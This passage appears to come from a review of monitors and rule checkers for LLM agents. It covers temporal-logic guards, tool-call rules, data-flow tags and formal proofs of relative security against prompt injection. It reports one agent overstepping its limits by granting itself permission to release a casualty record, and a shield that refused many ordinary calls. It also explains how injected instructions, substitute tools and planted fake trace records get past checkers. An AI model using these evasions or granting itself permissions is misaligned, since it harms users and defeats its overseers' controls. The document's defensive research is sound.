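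| Conversations | SpecGuard: detection | SpecGuard: false alarms | Best guard model: detection | Best guard model: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% | 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% | 0.9% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% | 6.5% |

The guard models judged each turn separately, so they could not detect patterns across turns. The comparison therefore doesn't show that temporal logic beats a model that reads the whole conversation. A better test of the temporal rules is to switch off the six that span two turns. With those six rules on, SpecGuard detected 25, 172 and 184 more harmful conversations in the three sets and raised 1, 14 and 5 more false alarms. The extra detections were between 1% and 11% of the harmful conversations, so most detections came from the single-turn rules.

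Li and colleagues prove that the monitor reports a pattern exactly when the corresponding formula is true of the trace. The proof doesn't cover the earlier step, in which 52 fixed text matchers turn the messages into the 15 propositions that the formulas use. Li and colleagues acknowledge that propositions based on scattered surface cues become unstable under paraphrase, and that publishing the rules could help attackers adapt. The test conversations came from existing benchmarks, so the results don't show how well the matchers would work against someone who had studied them.

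### Actions that no rule names

Rules about tool calls miss actions that nobody thought to cover. The five generic rules missed the harmful last step in 136 of the 483 STAC attacks. According to Kekatos and colleagues, these attacks end in actions outside the five classes, such as editing a spam rule, changing a calendar or adding text to an existing file. At least one of the 136 doesn't fit this explanation, since chain 395 ends in an approved deletion. But missing classes probably explain most of them, because when the team corrected the classes it had assigned to tools by hand, STAC detection rose only from 71.8% to 73.1%, or about six more attacks.

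Even when a rule covers an action, an agent may be able to use a substitute. In the evacuation simulation by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, one rule restricted where a casualty record could go. Three of the five tools that could put a record somewhere, including one that wrote summaries, never triggered the rule. An attack that the checker normally blocked could succeed through another tool, or through similar steps in a different order. The team had found each gap by accident. It then wrote a test that tries to put a record in a forbidden place with each of the five tools and checks that every attempt is refused. All five tools now pass.

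AgenticRei and Progent use default denial, which blocks actions nobody anticipated, as well as harmless ones the firm forgot to permit. It doesn't help if a permitted tool has an effect nobody noticed. For example, an agent allowed to write summaries can still include private data in them.

A rule about an effect covers every tool that produces it. If the firm forbade any call that commits money to an unconfirmed payee, instead of naming the transfer tool, the rule would also cover a tool for scheduling payments. To apply such a rule, the checker must determine what each call would do. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues do this by trying each call on a copy of their simulated world, which takes about five microseconds per event. Describing every tool's effects correctly is the larger burden, and the three overlooked tools show how easily developers get this wrong.

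This shield also stopped some missions. In 400 simulated missions, a scripted planner with no information about the rules reached a forbidden state in 77% without the shield and in none with it. The planner delivered the record every time without the shield and 85% of the time with it. In the missions it abandoned, the planner could not reach any permitted destination, so the refusals were correct. The team also ran 12 missions under each condition with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the planner. The shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission without an attack and 2.4 with one, so much of its interference was with ordinary work.

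Data-flow rules track information from its source to its destination, whichever tools carry it. The firm could forbid the agent from sending anything out once it has read a stranger's email, or it could tag private values and block any message that contains one. Either rule would catch a leak through a tool with a harmless name, provided the firm has marked every tool that can send data out. But the first rule stops the agent from answering its email, and the second can block a reply that the user wants. The second rule also requires tags to stay attached to the data when the agent rewrites or summarises it.

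### A false record in the trace

The payee rule, which fires on transfers to accounts missing from earlier account data, trusts the trace, and outsiders can write part of it.

Kekatos and colleagues tested this weakness on the 403 successful banking attacks that the rule had flagged. They gave each recording one extra line that named the attacker's account and looked like a genuine account record. The rule then treated the attacker as a known payee in 379 runs (94.0%). The corresponding rule for email recipients failed in 201 of 203 runs (99.0%). Mentioning the account in ordinary prose never worked, because the checker looks only for structured entries. They didn't run any agents, so the test shows only the effect on the checker.

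The email rule accepted only tool results, but it still failed because the planted line took the form of a tool result. The team therefore made a value count only if it came in the answer to a lookup that the agent had issued. None of the planted lines worked against this version. The table shows the banking results.

| Rule | Detection rate | Benign firing rate | Flagged attacks that a false record hides |
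|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown payee, simple check | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94.0% |
| Unknown payee, value must answer a lookup | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

The two payee rules score the same on the original recordings, so a firm that tested them only on those recordings would have no reason to prefer either. But if every attacker had planted such a line, the simple check would have detected only 24 of the 576 successful attacks (4%), while the stricter check would still have detected 403. The attacks in the original recordings target the agent, not the checker. To compare checkers, a firm also needs attacks on the evidence that each checker uses.

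Kekatos and colleagues claim their result only for the kinds of planted line they tested. The stricter check doesn't protect against an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or has taken over the tool that answers it. The firm should also count only calls to trusted records as lookups, because planted text often reaches an agent in the answer to a call, such as one that reads the inbox. The team also proposes that a trusted contact should date from before the session and that each approval should name the exact payee and amount, but it could not test these proposals because the recordings lack the necessary information.

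An agent can also create a false record itself. In the evacuation simulation, the agent could use the tools that grant permission to release data. It granted itself permission and then released a record. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues fixed this by recording who issued each permission and ignoring any issued by the agent. Agent-C's confirmation tool would need a similar fix.

### What a proof can guarantee

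Tests cover only the attacks that someone has tried. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves results about whole classes of attack, and the proof assistant Isabelle has checked every proof. The proofs concern agents that settle on a plan before they read any untrusted text. The plan lists the calls that the task requires, and a language model carries out steps such as summarising an email. The model might obey an instruction in the email and make an extra call.

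In Dongol's definitions, a monitor has a starting state, a function that allows or denies each request, and a function that updates the state as the agent works. The real agent is compared with a reference agent, which has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. Suppose that the user's secrets are *s*₁ in one run and *s*₂ in another. The two runs are a leak if the attacker supplies the same text in both but observes different outgoing calls. The real agent is relatively secure if, for all *s*₁ and *s*₂,

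the real agent leaks (*s*₁, *s*₂) → the reference agent leaks (*s*₁, *s*₂)

For example, a user might let an assistant send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If hidden instructions in an email make the assistant send the calendar, this doesn't count against the assistant, because the sender could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the instructions also make it send a password reset code, the assistant is insecure, because the reference agent would never send the code.

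Dongol's main theorem concerns a monitor that permanently withdraws certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If these include every tool that an injected instruction could call, the agent is relatively secure. This holds for every plan and every way the model might interpret the text, so an attacker can't get around the monitor by rewording the instruction. But if the agent reads an email first and locks its sending tool in a later step, an injected call can go out in between.

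The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Each injected instruction leads to a single call.
- The moments at which the model obeys don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- Every call and every read of untrusted text goes through the monitor.
- The attacker sees the content and order of outgoing calls, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals.

If a developer forgot to withdraw one of the tools that an injection could call, the guarantee would no longer apply.

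The guarantee is also narrower than the office needs. It covers leaks, but R1 is meant to stop payments to strangers, which can happen without a leak. The guarantee doesn't apply to agents that choose each call as they go, as the office agent does. Even with a fixed plan, the monitor would withdraw the transfer tool as soon as the agent read its inbox, so the agent couldn't pay Harlow's invoice. This loss doesn't violate Dongol's criterion, because the reference agent has the same monitor. A monitor that denied every call would count as secure, so the firm would have to check separately that the agent can still do its work.

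The definition can also be too permissive. Suppose an agent normally tells a sender whether their guess at a secret is right. An injection that reveals the whole secret would then count as secure, because the sender could already have told any two secrets apart by guessing one of them. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rejects this case, and the main theorem also holds under it.

Dongol also examines tags on private data, using a simplified model of a system called CaMeL. Blocking every message that contains a tagged value prevents the leak, but it also blocks the honest reply. If the tags follow the data but not the decisions based on it, an injection can still leak information by influencing which of two harmless messages the agent sends. Dongol demonstrates both problems with small formal examples, which don't show how often they would occur in a working agent.

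Approvals let the agent keep its tools, but they have to be specific. If the user approves the next use of a sending tool, whatever the message, an injected call can use that approval first and send private data. Approving the exact message prevents this, because an injected call can then send only that message. This supports the requirement in R1 that the user confirm the payee and the amount. A small leak remains, because an attacker who can see exactly when the message is sent may learn whether some private data is identical to it.
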